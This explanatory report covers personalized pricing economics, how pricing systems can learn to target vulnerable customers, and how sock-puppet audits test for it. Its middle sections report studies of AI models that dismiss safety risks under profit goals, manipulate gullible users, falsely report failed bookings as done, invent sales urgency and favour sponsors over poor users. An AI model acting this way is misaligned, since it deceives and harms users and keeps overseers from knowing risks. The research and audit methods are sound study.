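- **The benchmark.** The company later chose a single price of $249, not $327. Measured against $249, the capped personal prices cut consumer surplus by 11%.
- **The value judgement.** Adding up surplus treats a dollar as equally important whoever gets it. When the researchers gave more weight to customers with little surplus, personal prices came out ahead of $327 even without the cap, by 1% or 39% depending on the weights.

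The researchers then tested the predictions in a second experiment in autumn 2015, with 5,315 new small businesses. They assigned about a quarter of them to a price of $99, a quarter to $249 and half to a personal price of at most $499. Sign-up rates were 23%, 15% and 15%, respectively, and revenue per prospect was $22.57, $37.79 and $41.59. The model had predicted $41.05 for personal prices, close to the actual result. Personal prices brought in about 10% more per prospect than the $249 price, but the evidence for this difference was suggestive, not conclusive (*p* = 0.069).

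Restricting the data that the site could use to set prices did not reliably help customers. In simulations of 62 combinations of facts such as location, job category and employee benefits, customers always had less surplus than under the single price, and the best combination preserved 87% of it. Customers did worse when the site could use only employee benefits than when it could also use company type and the number of vacancies.

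A ban on using certain information can also move losses from one group of customers to another. *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing* (2025) models a seller that must obey a non-discrimination rule and finds that buyers with mid-range valuations benefit, while those with high valuations lose all their surplus and those with low valuations can no longer buy.

The profit figures are strong evidence because a second sample confirmed them. The consumer surplus figures come from the model and depend on the assumption that each business knew what the service was worth to it. That is a fair approximation for a company filling a vacancy but less so for a tired person taking out a loan at midnight.

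### The case for personalized pricing

The best argument for personalized pricing is that it lets sellers serve people who would pay more than it costs to serve them, but less than a single price set for richer or keener customers. Each of these extra sales creates value that would not otherwise exist.

Lower prices also often go to poorer buyers, as in Steinberg's milk example. The tech trade association CCIA argues that a dollar saved is worth more to someone on a tight budget. CCIA represents companies with an interest in personalized pricing, but ZipRecruiter's lower prices for small firms fit its argument.

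A poor buyer may gain even when a seller charges the most she can pay. Someone with $15 left this month will pay at most $15 for a gym pass, even if it would do her $40 worth of good. If the seller charges her $15, she still gains $25. Higher profits can also pay for products that would not exist at a single price, as Elegido argues. If sellers still end up with too much money, a government can tax them and redistribute it.

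The point about poor buyers comes from *Algorithmic Price Discrimination* (Bar-Gill, 2019), a law professor's essay that also identifies where the argument fails. Each step of the argument assumes that a product is worth at least as much to buyers as they are willing to pay. If so, a seller who charges no more than a buyer is willing to pay cannot leave that buyer worse off than not buying, and an extra sale above cost cannot destroy value. The assumption holds for Dana, Fay and Gus, but Erik is willing to pay more than the product is worth to him.

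### When willingness to pay includes a mistake

Bar-Gill treats willingness to pay as the sum of a preference and a misperception. In his main example, two people will each go to the gym about once a month and get the same benefit, but one believes he will go every week and so is willing to pay more.

Mistakes about the price have the same effect as mistakes about the benefit. Bar-Gill describes a credit card that is worth $60 to a customer and has a $50 annual fee and a $25 late fee. The customer takes the card because she expects never to pay late, but she pays late twice. The card costs her $100, leaving her $40 worse off than if she had refused it.

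Sellers have reason to encourage buyers to overestimate a product's value and to correct underestimates, so Bar-Gill expects overestimates to be more common. A seller can profit from an overestimate without knowing about it. The gym needs only the $25 figure to set Erik's price, even though $15 of that is an error.

Bar-Gill's diagrams assume that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises and that everyone overestimates by the same amount, *b*. If the seller charges all buyers their full willingness to pay, each one loses exactly *b*. The effect on total surplus is less clear, because a single price keeps out some people who should buy, while personal prices draw in some who should not. Let *v* be the highest true worth of the product to anyone and *c* its cost. In these diagrams the waste from people kept out is proportional to ((*v* − *c* − *b*)/2)², and the waste from people drawn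 in is proportional to *b*². Personal prices therefore raise total surplus only if

*b* < (*v* − *c*)/3.

Suppose a gym has a cost of $5 and its keenest customer gets $35 of value. If customers overestimate the gym's value to them by more than $10, personalized pricing makes the market less efficient as well as hurting customers.

It also matters who makes the mistakes. Bar-Gill suggests that richer people may make fewer because they can pay for advice. If so, people who value the product least will overestimate its value most, and when the product is cheap to supply, more of them will buy it when they shouldn't. This weakens the claim that personalized prices favour the poor, since a poor buyer's mistake can raise a price that their small budget would otherwise keep low.

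Personalized pricing has a different effect when consumers instead undervalue a product. For example, people who underestimate their future medical costs undervalue health insurance. If a seller charges each of them what they are willing to pay, they still get a gain they did not expect, and more people buy cover. Total surplus is higher than under a single price, but consumers may be better or worse off.

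A stranded passenger in a hurry may still know exactly what a ride is worth to her. In that case, a higher fare in Bar-Gill's model only moves money from her to the company. Whether that exploits her is a moral question that cannot be answered with the model.

Bar-Gill proposes capping each person's price at the product's true worth to that person, or requiring the seller to tell each buyer what that worth is. Both remedies require someone to separate a buyer's real preferences from their mistakes about the product, and he concedes that sellers have little incentive to do it. An auditor has to make the same distinction, which takes evidence of worth that does not come from the purchase itself. At a gym, for example, the auditor could check door records to see how often people who paid high prices turned up.

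### Charging people for being naive

A pricing system can exploit buyers' mistakes through fees as well as the headline price. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2017), in *Naïveté-Based Discrimination*, studied a bank that can tell which customers will overdraw more than others. They compared two possible reasons for the extra overdrafts and found opposite effects.

In one example, a bank without rivals charges a monthly fee and a fee for each unit of overdraft. Accounts and overdrafts cost it nothing to provide. A quarter of customers are heavy users, who overdraw by two units more than light users at any given overdraft fee. If the bank cannot tell the two groups apart, it maximizes profit by charging a monthly fee of about $4.13 and an overdraft fee of $0.50.

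If heavy users overdraw because they like the convenience, a bank that can identify them drops the overdraft fee to zero. It charges them $11 a month and everyone else $5. The heavy users lose the $5 of surplus they used to keep, but the fee no longer discourages useful overdrafts, so total surplus rises slightly.

Suppose heavy users overdraw by mistake, for example by mistiming their bills. They expect to use their accounts like everyone else, so they won't pay a higher monthly fee. The bank can profit from them only through the overdraft fee, which it raises to $2 for them while cutting their monthly fee to $3. Each of them loses $4, compared with $1 before. The bank's average profit per customer rises from about $5.13 to $5.50, but total surplus falls from about $4.88 to $4.50, because the high fee deters overdrafts that customers would have found useful.

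An auditor can examine how a bank changes its fees after learning that a customer overdraws often. A lower overdraft fee with a higher monthly fee suggests that the bank is responding to the customer's preference. A higher overdraft fee suggests that it is responding to the customer's mistake, provided the auditor has ruled out a higher cost of lending to that customer.

The loss of total surplus does not occur in every market. Mobile phone customers who understand their plans may cut their calls short to avoid charges for extra minutes. If the company can identify these customers perfectly, it has no reason to impose those charges on them, and total surplus reaches its maximum. A car dealer will offer useless rust-proofing to the buyers who accept it whether or not it can spot them in advance, so identifying them does not change total surplus. Heidhues and Kőszegi acknowledge that direct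 evidence of firms sorting customers by naivety was limited when they wrote, though they argue that firms probably do it.

### What competition changes

Suppose a second gym with the same costs opens across the street, and customers don't care which one they use. Each gym undercuts the other until everyone pays $5, so neither can profit from knowing that Dana would pay $30. Erik pays $5 for a pass worth $10 and gains despite his mistake. If the pass is worth only $3 to him, competition doesn't stop him from buying it, but it cuts his loss from $22 to $2.

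Real rivals are rarely identical or equally close, so they keep some power to raise prices. Even so, Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that personal pricing may intensify competition for price-sensitive customers until sellers as a group are worse off than with uniform prices. Customers who compare offers gain much more from this than those too rushed or confused to look at a second app.

Competition also lowers only the prices that customers notice. In the bank example, rivals compete away all the profit by lowering the monthly fee until they are paying new customers $1 to join. The overdraft fee stays at $0.50 because naive customers expect to pay little of it and so do not choose a bank based on it. Careful customers end up with about $5.13 of surplus and naive ones with about $4.13.

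If the banks then learn to tell naive customers from careful ones, the naive customers' surplus falls to $3, because they face the $2 overdraft fee. The careful customers' surplus falls to $5, because profits from naive customers' mistakes no longer subsidize their accounts. Both groups lose, and the banks don't gain, because they make no profit before or after the change.

Rival sellers may also set similar prices without agreeing to. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Creel and colleagues, 2025) models two firms that each use software to decide whether a customer gets the full price or a discount. If the firms buy similar data or build on the same underlying model, their software tends to make the same mistakes. When both firms follow their software's predictions, consumers are always worse off as those mistakes become more alike.

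Suppose each of two ride apps classifies 80% of customers correctly, and customers always take the cheaper offer. A customer who could pay the full fare gets no discount from either app 64% of the time if the apps make their mistakes independently, and 80% of the time if they use the same software. The change is worse for a customer who can afford only the discounted fare, because she can't afford either ride when both apps refuse her a discount. This happens 4% of the time with independent apps and 20% of the time with the same software.

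Firms can profit from this overlap because neither has to worry that the other will undercut it. The benefit is greatest when customers are quick to switch to the cheaper offer. Suppose half of all customers could pay the full price, and the full price has four times the margin of the discounted price. The firms then earn more when their mistakes overlap, as long as fewer than a third of those customers would accept the more expensive of two offers. Jo and colleagues also found that a firm will sometimes choose less accurate software because its mistakes match a rival's.

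Shared suppliers limit what an auditor can learn by comparing sellers. If two apps quote a stranded passenger the same high fare, drivers may be scarce, or both apps may have bought their predictions from the same supplier. Before using one app's fare as a benchmark for the other's, the auditor should find out where each gets its data and software.

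## How can a pricing system learn to target vulnerable people?

A bank can charge careless customers a higher overdraft fee only if it can tell who they are. But a pricing system can single out vulnerable people without anyone intending it. If it tries different prices, records who buys and charges more where few people refuse, it will tend to raise prices for anyone who finds it hard to refuse.

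### Learning from refusals

In another version of the airport example, it is after midnight and the trains have stopped. Some of the ride company's passengers are stranded, while others could take a night bus or call a friend. The company has no record of who is stranded, but its app records how often each person has opened it in the past ten minutes, which the engineers use to track down crashes. A pricing system could use this data as follows.

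1. It shows each passenger a fare of $40, $50 or $60 at random until 1,000 people have seen each fare.
2. It records who books and who doesn't.
3. It searches the company's data for facts that separate the people who book from those who refuse. The number of app openings turns out to be one.
4. It charges each group the fare that earned the most from that group, and keeps testing on new passengers.

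Each ride costs $20 to provide, and the test gives these results:

| Passengers who saw each fare | $40 | $50 | $60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 who opened the app three times or more | 405 rides, $8,100 profit | 340 rides, $10,200 profit | 270 rides, $10,800 profit |
| 500 who opened it once or twice | 321 rides, $6,420 profit | 208 rides, $6,240 profit | 114 rides, $4,560 profit |

The system therefore charges the repeat openers $60 and everyone else $40. This raises profit per 1,000 passengers to $17,220, from $16,440 at the best single fare of $50.

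Suppose a researcher had asked every passenger about other ways of getting home. Of every 1,000 passengers, 360 were stranded, meaning they had no other way home, and 300 of those were repeat openers, because people without an alternative keep checking the fare. Among stranded passengers, 95% would pay $40, 90% would pay $50 and 80% would pay $60. Among the others, 60%, 35% and 15% would pay those amounts. Under the two fares, stranded passengers who ride pay about $56 on average and the others pay about $42, although whether a passenger was stranded was never an input.

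Compared with the single $50 fare, 27 fewer stranded passengers ride and 70 more of the other passengers do. The company sells more rides overall, so a manager watching total sales would see only an improvement.

The result follows from a more general form of the pricing rule in the ZipRecruiter model. If bookings fall by ε% when the price rises by 1%, the best price *p* for a ride that costs *c* satisfies

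(*p* − *c*) / *p* = 1 / ε.

The left side is the markup as a share of the price. With a cost of $20, a group with an ε of 2 gets a fare of $40, and a group with an ε of 1.5 gets $60. The rule doesn't include the reason a group is less sensitive to price, so an executive on expenses and a nurse who has missed the last train can get the same fare.

Deleting the count of app openings might not close the gap. Stranded passengers probably differ from the rest in other ways, such as where they stand or how many times they retype the address, and any of these could be a proxy for being stranded.

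If customers come back often enough, a seller can learn to target vulnerable people without any facts about their circumstances. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which rival sellers each keep a separate margin for every customer, starting at $3 above cost. A seller raises that margin by about $1 after a sale and lowers it by about 50 cents when the customer goes elsewhere. On average, the margin keeps climbing as long as the customer accepts more than one offer in three. A ride app with this rule would repeatedly raise the fare for a night-shift worker who had no other way home. An auditor checking the app's inputs would find only the worker's past bookings.

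Something similar may have happened at Princeton Review, a US tutoring company whose prices varied by neighbourhood and were higher where many people of Asian descent live. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) presumes that the company did not intend this, and suggests that it may have tested prices by area and then charged more where people kept buying. This explanation is a conjecture, but it requires only the four steps above.

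### Discounts for people who might leave

A company can reach the same result with vouchers, such as $10 off a list fare of $50. Each voucher cuts the profit on a ride from $30 to $20, so it pays only if it makes a passenger more than one and a half times as likely to book. In general, a voucher worth *d* on a margin of *m* pays if

*q*₁ / *q*₀ > *m* / (*m* − *d*),

where *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the chances of a booking without and with the voucher.

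Vouchers raise the share of passengers who buy from 35% to 60% among those with another way home, which increases profit. Among stranded passengers, the share rises only from 90% to 95%, and profit per 100 passengers falls from $2,700 to $1,900. A system that learns who responds to vouchers will therefore withhold them from people who would have paid anyway, including people who had no choice. Whether this leaves those people worse off depends on the list fare the company would have set without vouchers. Over months or years, the same logic can produce a loyalty penalty, in which existing customers pay more than comparable new ones.

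*Different Prices for the Same Ride* (Consumer Reports, 2026) reports that the US ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft both acknowledge using personal data for promotions, including "re-engagement offers" to people who have not used the app for a while. Neither company gave a complete list of the factors it uses. The economist Mark Tremblay found that the share of Lyft rides with an advertised discount rose from 1.9% in 2023 to about 21% in 2025, while Uber's share rose from 8.5% to about 12%.

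Gretchen Forsyth, a legally blind 75-year-old near Las Vegas, told the magazine that she relies on the two apps for groceries and doctors' appointments and feels "trapped". The article does not show that she pays more than other riders, but a passenger who cannot stop using an app will not qualify for an offer aimed at people who have stopped.

### What firms know, and what they do with it

A pricing system can learn to target vulnerable people faster if the company already has data that signals vulnerability. Evidence that a company has such data is much easier to find than evidence that it uses the data to set prices.

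| Vulnerability | Possible signal | Evidence that a firm can obtain it | Evidence that a firm prices on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Low phone battery | Strong: Uber described its effect on riders | Weak: one newspaper report, which Uber denied |
| Urgency | Predicted importance of a trip | Moderate: Lyft patents | Weak: patents only |
| Cognitive limits | Slow or inaccurate typing, unusual way of holding the phone | Moderate: Uber patents | Weak: patents only |
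| Financial distress | Missed payments | Strong for lenders, weaker for shops and apps | Lenders price on them to cover risk, which makes any further markup hard to see |
| Financial distress | Trips that suggest a single working parent | Moderate: an Uber patent | Weak: the patent concerns advertising |

In 2016, Keith Chen, then Uber's head of economic research, discussed phone batteries on the NPR podcast *Hidden Brain*. Surge pricing multiplies fares when demand is high, and Quartz's *Uber has pinpointed the moment you're most likely to pay for surge* quotes Chen calling battery level "one of the strongest predictors" of whether a rider will accept it. Many riders wait 10 or 15 minutes to see if the surge ends, but those with less than 5% of their battery left worry about getting home at all. Chen said that Uber "absolutely" did not use this to raise fares. According to WAMC's *This Is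 Your Brain on Uber* (2016), the app reads the battery level to determine when to switch to power-saving mode.

The denial covers less than it seems to, because a system that learned from refusals could pick up the same urgency through other data.

Chen also described a misperception in the interview. Riders see a surge of exactly 2 as an arbitrary markup, but they take 2.1 to be the result of a careful calculation. A pricing system that tried both multipliers would learn which one sells better, even with no model of why.

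The companies' patents go further than their public statements. Lyft's patents describe "sensitivity" scores that can predict how important a trip or an arrival is, and a score for willingness to pay a higher fare. Uber's describe using a phone's sensors and the owner's past behaviour, including how quickly and accurately someone types an address, how fast they walk and the angle at which they hold the phone. One of its advertising patents describes inferring that a person who regularly rides to a day care centre or school and then to work may be a single working parent. An examiner's review on the website Prosecution Insights quotes another application, for shared rides, that claims a way to predict whether a rider will pay more for a more predictable journey time.

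A patent shows that a company worked out a method and wanted to own it, but companies patent some ideas they never build, sometimes to block rivals. The signals are also ambiguous, since a person who types slowly and badly may be wearing gloves rather than confused or drunk.

Uber and Lyft both deny using personal data to set base fares. Lyft says it doesn't sort customers into segments for this purpose. Uber told Consumer Reports that it uses no "rider-specific behavioral characteristics", but the magazine points out that this leaves open the use of data about larger groups of riders. When the magazine found that volunteers saw different fares for the same trips, Uber attributed the differences to changing market conditions, "not personalization", in its *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026). Chen, now at the University of California, Los Angeles, told the magazine that many companies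 base prices on behaviour and context and "don't even necessarily need your personal data".

Outside ride-hailing, the best-known reports concern signs of wealth more than signs of vulnerability. The US House Oversight Committee's *Letter to Lyft* (2026) cites press articles about the travel site Orbitz steering Mac users to pricier hotels and about airlines charging solo and business travellers more. A Mac or a work trip suggests that the buyer can afford a higher price. The published evidence that any firm deliberately prices on confusion or distress is much weaker, but this doesn't rule out a pricing system learning to do so without the firm intending it.

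### Who sets the goal?

Every system described so far pursues a goal that the seller chose. The profit formula includes the customer only as a probability of buying, so customers can influence the outcome only by refusing to buy. Vulnerability makes refusing harder. A seller may add limits, as ZipRecruiter's managers did when they capped their prices, but customers have no say in that decision.

Sellers do have a commercial reason for restraint, because customers who feel cheated may not come back. A company that maximizes profit over several years should therefore hold back more than one that maximizes tonight's profit. This protects customers who can leave much more than it protects Forsyth, who has nowhere else to go, or a tourist who will never use the app in that city again.

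A goal can also change how a system handles information unrelated to price. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested eight language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, on business scenarios with ambiguous signs of a safety problem. The prompts were identical except that some included an instruction to maximize profitability. Across 3,600 trials, that instruction made the models 6.8 percentage points more likely to dismiss the risk and 13.9 points less likely to recommend telling the board, although no prompt told them to play down risks. In their written reasoning, the models often acknowledged the concern and then cited profit as a reason to dismiss it.

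Training can produce manipulation that singles out vulnerable people, although this is harder to produce by accident than a general bias of this kind. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Most users rated the chatbot sensibly, but 2% were gullible and rewarded it for encouraging their bad habits. After several rounds of training, the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour such as drug use in that 2% and gave everyone else sound advice. It told them apart by cues in their background descriptions, even when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible.

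A thumbs-up plays the same role here as a purchase does in a pricing system, so the experiment has two lessons for an auditor. First, a test on typical users would have passed the chatbot, because its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity did not change when 2% of users were gullible. Second, a fix can lead to a different kind of manipulation. In a version where the chatbot booked tickets, it learned to lie that failed bookings had gone through. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying and instead talked users out of booking. The users in these experiments were language models, and nobody has shown the same result with real customers.

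### Language models that sell

Later work optimized models for sales instead of ratings. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) optimized models to win over simulated customers and found that a 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. In *EvoEmo* (2025), seller models optimized for price negotiation began inventing urgency, for example by threatening to raise the price unless the buyer committed within five rounds. They also made false claims about a product's condition and the demand for it.

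These sellers applied pressure, but that does not show they charged each buyer according to that buyer's weakness. The closest evidence of such pricing comes from *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), which found that, when bargaining, the most successful model sellers opened far above cost and came down over several rounds. Buyers paid different prices depending on how hard they resisted, yet nearly all the possible deals still closed. Buyers that conceded quickly revealed how much they were willing to pay. The buyers were models too, but urgency and confusion can also make people concede early.

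*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) trains a seller to negotiate with several buyers at once, each in a separate channel. The seller has to find the buyer with the highest hidden budget, then focus on getting as much as possible from them.

AI sellers that have not been trained on profits can be surprisingly bad at exploiting an advantage. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), five models haggled over goods while the researchers varied which side knew more. In every model the less-informed side did better, the opposite of what standard theory predicts. That side captured well over half of the gain from the trade, whether it was the buyer or the seller. A company that puts a general-purpose chatbot in charge of haggling may therefore end up treating uninformed buyers generously, but it should not expect this to last if it trains the chatbot on the company's profits.

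These models still have difficulty learning what each customer will tolerate. In Ahmed and colleagues' market, eleven models took turns playing a seller against 24 customers with hidden preferences, and learned only which offer won each time. Profit depended more on margin per sale than on the number of sales. Claude Opus 4.6 earned the most, $2,976, although Gemini 3.1 Pro won more customers. Even the best model captured less than a third of the profit available to a seller who knew everything. Thompson sampling, an old and much simpler learning algorithm, earned $1,426, more than nine of the 21 versions tested, so a seller doesn't need an advanced model to price this way.

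The goal in a model's prompt also affects the prices it sets. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) had models play experts who sell a cheap or an expensive treatment to customers who cannot judge which one they need. In a competitive version of the market, a model told to be self-interested charged 8 on average for either treatment, as did a model given no objective. A model told to maximize efficiency charged 2 for the cheap treatment and 6 for the expensive one.

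Market rules can also restrain an LLM seller. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), simulated sellers faced rising platform fees, debts or a price war. When the market combined reputation scores with warrants, deception fell close to zero among sellers facing rising fees or debts, but the protection was less effective in the price war.

### Assistants that shop

Chatbots that recommend products serve both the user and the company that earns money from the recommendation. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models to act as a flight-booking assistant whose instructions suggested favouring certain airlines. Eighteen of the models recommended the favoured flight more than half the time, although it cost nearly twice as much as an equivalent one.

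The models also recommended the expensive flight more often to apparently well-off users (64% of the time) than to apparently poorer ones (49%). Defenders of personalized pricing expect this pattern, and the gap widened when the models reasoned before answering. But when users asked for a specific airline, some open models interrupted poorer users with a sponsored alternative more often than richer ones. Llama-4 Maverick, when it reasoned first, did so 53% of the time for poorer users and 31% for richer ones.

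To separate the two loyalties, the researchers modelled the chance that an assistant recommends the sponsored flight as

P = σ(α + β(*c*₀ − *c*₁)/*w* + γ*rc*₁).

Here *c*₀ and *c*₁ are the prices of the ordinary and the sponsored flight, *w* is the user's wealth and *r* is the commission rate. The function σ turns any number into a probability. β measures how much weight the model gives to the user's extra cost, γ measures how much weight it gives to the commission, and α measures how strongly it favours the sponsor regardless of either. Most models responded more consistently to the user's cost than to the commission, but almost all had a moderate or high baseline preference for the sponsor.

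The results were worst for people in financial trouble. The models recommended the more expensive flight 21% of the time when users could afford only the cheaper one, and 32% of the time when they could afford neither. In a separate test, a user in serious money trouble asked for advice, and the model had instructions to promote payday lenders when that was necessary for the user's benefit. Payday loans are short-term, high-cost loans. Nine of the ten models recommended the lender at least 60% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus did so at most 1% of the time, so the instruction did not force models to recommend the lender. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

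Users can defend themselves to some extent. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier sponsored-recommendation experiments on twelve models and found that a short request from the user, about thirty tokens long, removed the sponsor's advantage in all of them. This defence did not apply to harmful products. It also helps only people who know about it, and someone desperate for money is unlikely to.

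A pricing system may learn to use a customer's choice of AI assistant as a signal. *PriceBench* (2026) compared 23 models that book places to stay and found that they weigh price against review scores differently, even within one company's range. The price paid from the same set of listings therefore depends on which model does the shopping. If a seller could recognize the model, it could charge more to customers whose assistants give less weight to price. Customers on a cheaper subscription might not know that their assistant was one of these.

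### How much is a sales cue worth?

Sellers can influence an assistant with a few words in a product listing, such as a claim that stock is low. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measures the influence of these claims in money. Counting how often the assistant picks the product would hide differences between strong claims, because they all score close to 100%.

They start with two matched products at the same price and add a cue, such as "Only a few left in stock", to one of them. They then raise that product's price in steps, up to 26% above the other, until the assistant picks it no more than half the time. The price difference at that point is the cue's price-equivalent. Formally, if S(*g*) is the share of choices that the product wins at a premium of *g*, the price-equivalent is the smallest *g* for which S(*g*) ≤ ½. Assistants tend to pick whichever option comes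 first, so the cued product appears first in half the trials.

The researchers ran 113,472 trials on seven models, using headphones and coffee machines as the products. Six cues each won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but the price increase that offset each cue's advantage ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. With the strongest cue, a seller could charge about $121 for headphones and still win half the sales against an otherwise identical $100 pair. The order of two cues could also reverse between these measures. Saying that 9 out of 10 buyers keep a product, when the rival's listing says that 1 in 10 returns it, won fewer choices at equal prices than a scarcity claim did, but it offset a larger price increase.

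The figures describe particular models, prompts and product pairs, including older models such as GPT-4o, and the test customer had no characteristics. An auditor could adapt the method by describing the customer as rushed or confused in half the trials. If the same scarcity claim were then worth a 5% higher price with a calm customer and a 15% higher price with a rushed one, the assistant would be letting the seller charge more because the customer was rushed.

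### When sellers respond to assistants

Assistants could also protect their users while leaving everyone else worse off. In the bank example, naive customers' overdraft fees subsidized careful customers' accounts. If assistants help half of customers avoid such fees, sellers may raise the advertised price for everyone. People without assistants would then pay both the fees and the higher price, and they probably include many who are poor or struggle with technology.

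Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, simulated this in a car rental market in October 2026. Language models played 200 renters, their assistants and six sellers. The sellers advertised a daily rate of around $70, below their cost of $80. They made up the difference with a refuelling charge of up to $15 and a pre-selected add-on of up to $12, which customers could cancel online. Half the renters got an assistant that could cancel the add-on for them, and a tenth of the renters never had one. The sellers could not see who had an assistant.

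The assistants saved their users $13.70 per day while the sellers' terms stayed fixed. Once sellers could change their terms, the saving fell to $8.70. Of that $8.70, $5.00 came from lower bills and $3.70 from getting a car at all, since unassisted renters often failed to finish a booking and had to pay for taxis.

In the simulation, the cost to people without assistants was $0.40 a day, with a 95% interval from a saving of $0.60 to a loss of $1.30. A simpler model had forecast a cost of $3.60. The sellers raised their daily rate by $4.40, but they also cut fees, and those cuts applied to everyone. The first ten markets had shown a cost of $1.71, just distinguishable from zero, and adding twenty more markets lowered the average.

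The sellers' approach to fees largely determined who paid them. When the researchers replaced the sellers with a different language model, nearly all the fees disappeared. In another version, when a pricing tool set the fees, the share of offers without fees rose from 19% to 89%. Sellers could also counter renters' assistants by allowing cancellation only by phone. Renters with assistants then cancelled in time in only 13% of cases, compared with 97% when there were no obstacles.

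The reassuring result for people without assistants depends heavily on how the simulated renters behaved. They read the rental terms on 82% of days, while field studies find that only 0.1% to 1% of real shoppers open such terms. When the language-model sellers faced simple simulated renters who never read the terms, people without assistants paid an estimated $5.60 a day more, though the interval included zero.

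## How do tests with fake accounts work, and what have they found?

Outsiders can't read a company's pricing model, but they can pose as customers. In a sock-puppet audit, a tester creates fake accounts that are alike except for one chosen trait, sends them to a shop or an app, and compares the prices they get. The tester keeps everything else the same because real shoppers differ in hundreds of ways, any of which might explain why one pays more.

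### Running the test

A researcher could test in eight steps whether a hotel booking site charges more to people who are short of money.

1. Choose one trait to vary, in this case a browsing history that includes payday loan sites.
2. Create accounts that match in everything else a website can see, such as browser, screen size, language and date of registration.
3. Split the accounts into two groups at random, so that any flaw in the setup is as likely to affect one group as the other.
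4. Have one group visit loan sites for a week while the other visits recipe sites on the same schedule.
5. Make every account request the same room for the same dates, at the same moment and from the same network, and record the price after all fees and discounts.
6. Include twin accounts, which share even the browsing history, to measure noise.
7. Repeat the requests for many hotels over several days.
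8. Check whether the gap between the groups is larger than chance would produce, allowing for the number of comparisons.

Sending requests at the same time largely removes the effect of dynamic pricing, but the requests can still return different results if they reach different data centres, as Hannak, Soeller and colleagues found in *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* (2014). They therefore had their fake accounts contact a fixed server at each site from neighbouring internet addresses in Boston.

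Testers use twin accounts to measure the variation that remains, including variation from random price tests. Suppose a tester compares a Firefox account with a Safari account. A second Firefox account, identical to the first, shows how often prices differ for reasons unrelated to the browser. If prices differ between the twins for 2% of hotels and between the two browsers for 7%, the browser accounts for roughly five percentage points. The tester still can't tell which individual differences were noise.

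Exchange rates and the test itself can create false price differences. In *Crowd-assisted Search for Price Discrimination in E-Commerce*, Mikians, Gyarmati and colleagues (2013) compared prices in several currencies and kept only gaps too large for that day's highest and lowest exchange rates to explain. A test can change the prices it measures because hundreds of searches for one hotel may look like a surge in demand. In *An Empirical Study on Price Differentiation Based on System Fingerprints*, Hupperich, Tatang and colleagues (2017) discarded cases in which a price changed partway through a scan and stayed at the new level.

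### Is the gap larger than chance?

Suppose the researcher has three accounts in each group. The loan-site accounts see prices of $204, $206 and $207, and the recipe-site accounts see $200, $201 and $203. The average price is $4.33 higher for the loan-site accounts.

If browsing history made no difference, any three of the six accounts would have been equally likely to be the loan-site group. There are 20 ways to pick three accounts from six, and only the actual split and the same split with the groups swapped give a gap of $4.33 or more in either direction. Chance would therefore produce such a gap 2 times in 20, or 10% of the time. This calculation is called a permutation test. A result usually counts as significant only if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time, so three accounts per group can never be enough, even if the two groups' prices don't overlap. With four per group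 there are 70 splits, and chance would produce prices that don't overlap 2 times in 70, or about 3% of the time.

For larger groups, a computer reshuffles the labels perhaps 10,000 times and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the real one. The test doesn't require prices to follow a bell curve, so it suits online prices, where most accounts may see the same price while a few see a very different one.

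Testing many traits creates false alarms. A researcher who tests 20 traits that have no effect, each at the 5% level, has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" result. The simplest correction divides 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 traits would be tested at the 0.25% level. Hannak and colleagues produced more than 360 graphs of different traits and sites. A 5% test on each would have given about 18 false alarms even if no site had personalized anything.

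### How many accounts does a test need?

The number of accounts depends on the noise and on the smallest gap worth finding. If identical accounts see prices with a standard deviation of σ, and the tester wants to detect a gap of δ, each group needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

accounts. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level. The 0.84 comes from wanting 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap that really exists.

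If prices have a standard deviation of 7%, detecting a 5% gap ($10 on a $200 room) takes about 31 accounts per group, and detecting a 2% gap ($4) takes about 193. If the researcher tests 20 traits and corrects for multiple comparisons, detecting the 5% gap takes about 59 accounts per group.

These are numbers of accounts, not requests. Some sites assign each visitor to one version of a price test and keep them there for weeks. A thousand searches from one such account mostly reflect the same random assignment, so the permutation test should reshuffle whole accounts.

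The researcher needs fewer accounts if she also records prices before giving the accounts their histories. If an account's earlier prices have a correlation of 0.8 with its later ones, adjusting for them removes 64% of the variance, and the number of accounts needed falls from 193 to about 70.

### Making an account look vulnerable

A test for exploitation has to vary a signal of vulnerability, and companies have described some signals that a script can imitate. FTC staff reported in 2025 that location, browsing history and even mouse movements can affect the prices people see, according to *FTC releases initial findings on surveillance pricing study*, a summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Hepner (2026), citing the same FTC study in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, said that a shopper who picks rushed delivery may be profiled as less price sensitive.

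| Vulnerability | What the fake account does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Searches late at night for a room that same night, and checks again every few minutes | Rooms for tonight may cost more for everybody |
| Cognitive limits | Types slowly, makes mistakes, goes back and forth between pages | The site may take the odd behaviour for a bot |
| Financial distress | Visits payday loan and debt advice sites, then sorts hotels by price | The hotel site may never learn about the visits |

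The control group must match the test group in everything except the signal being tested. In the urgency test, both groups must search for a room for tonight, and only the test group should keep coming back to check. If only the test group searched for tonight, the test would measure dynamic pricing rather than personalized pricing.

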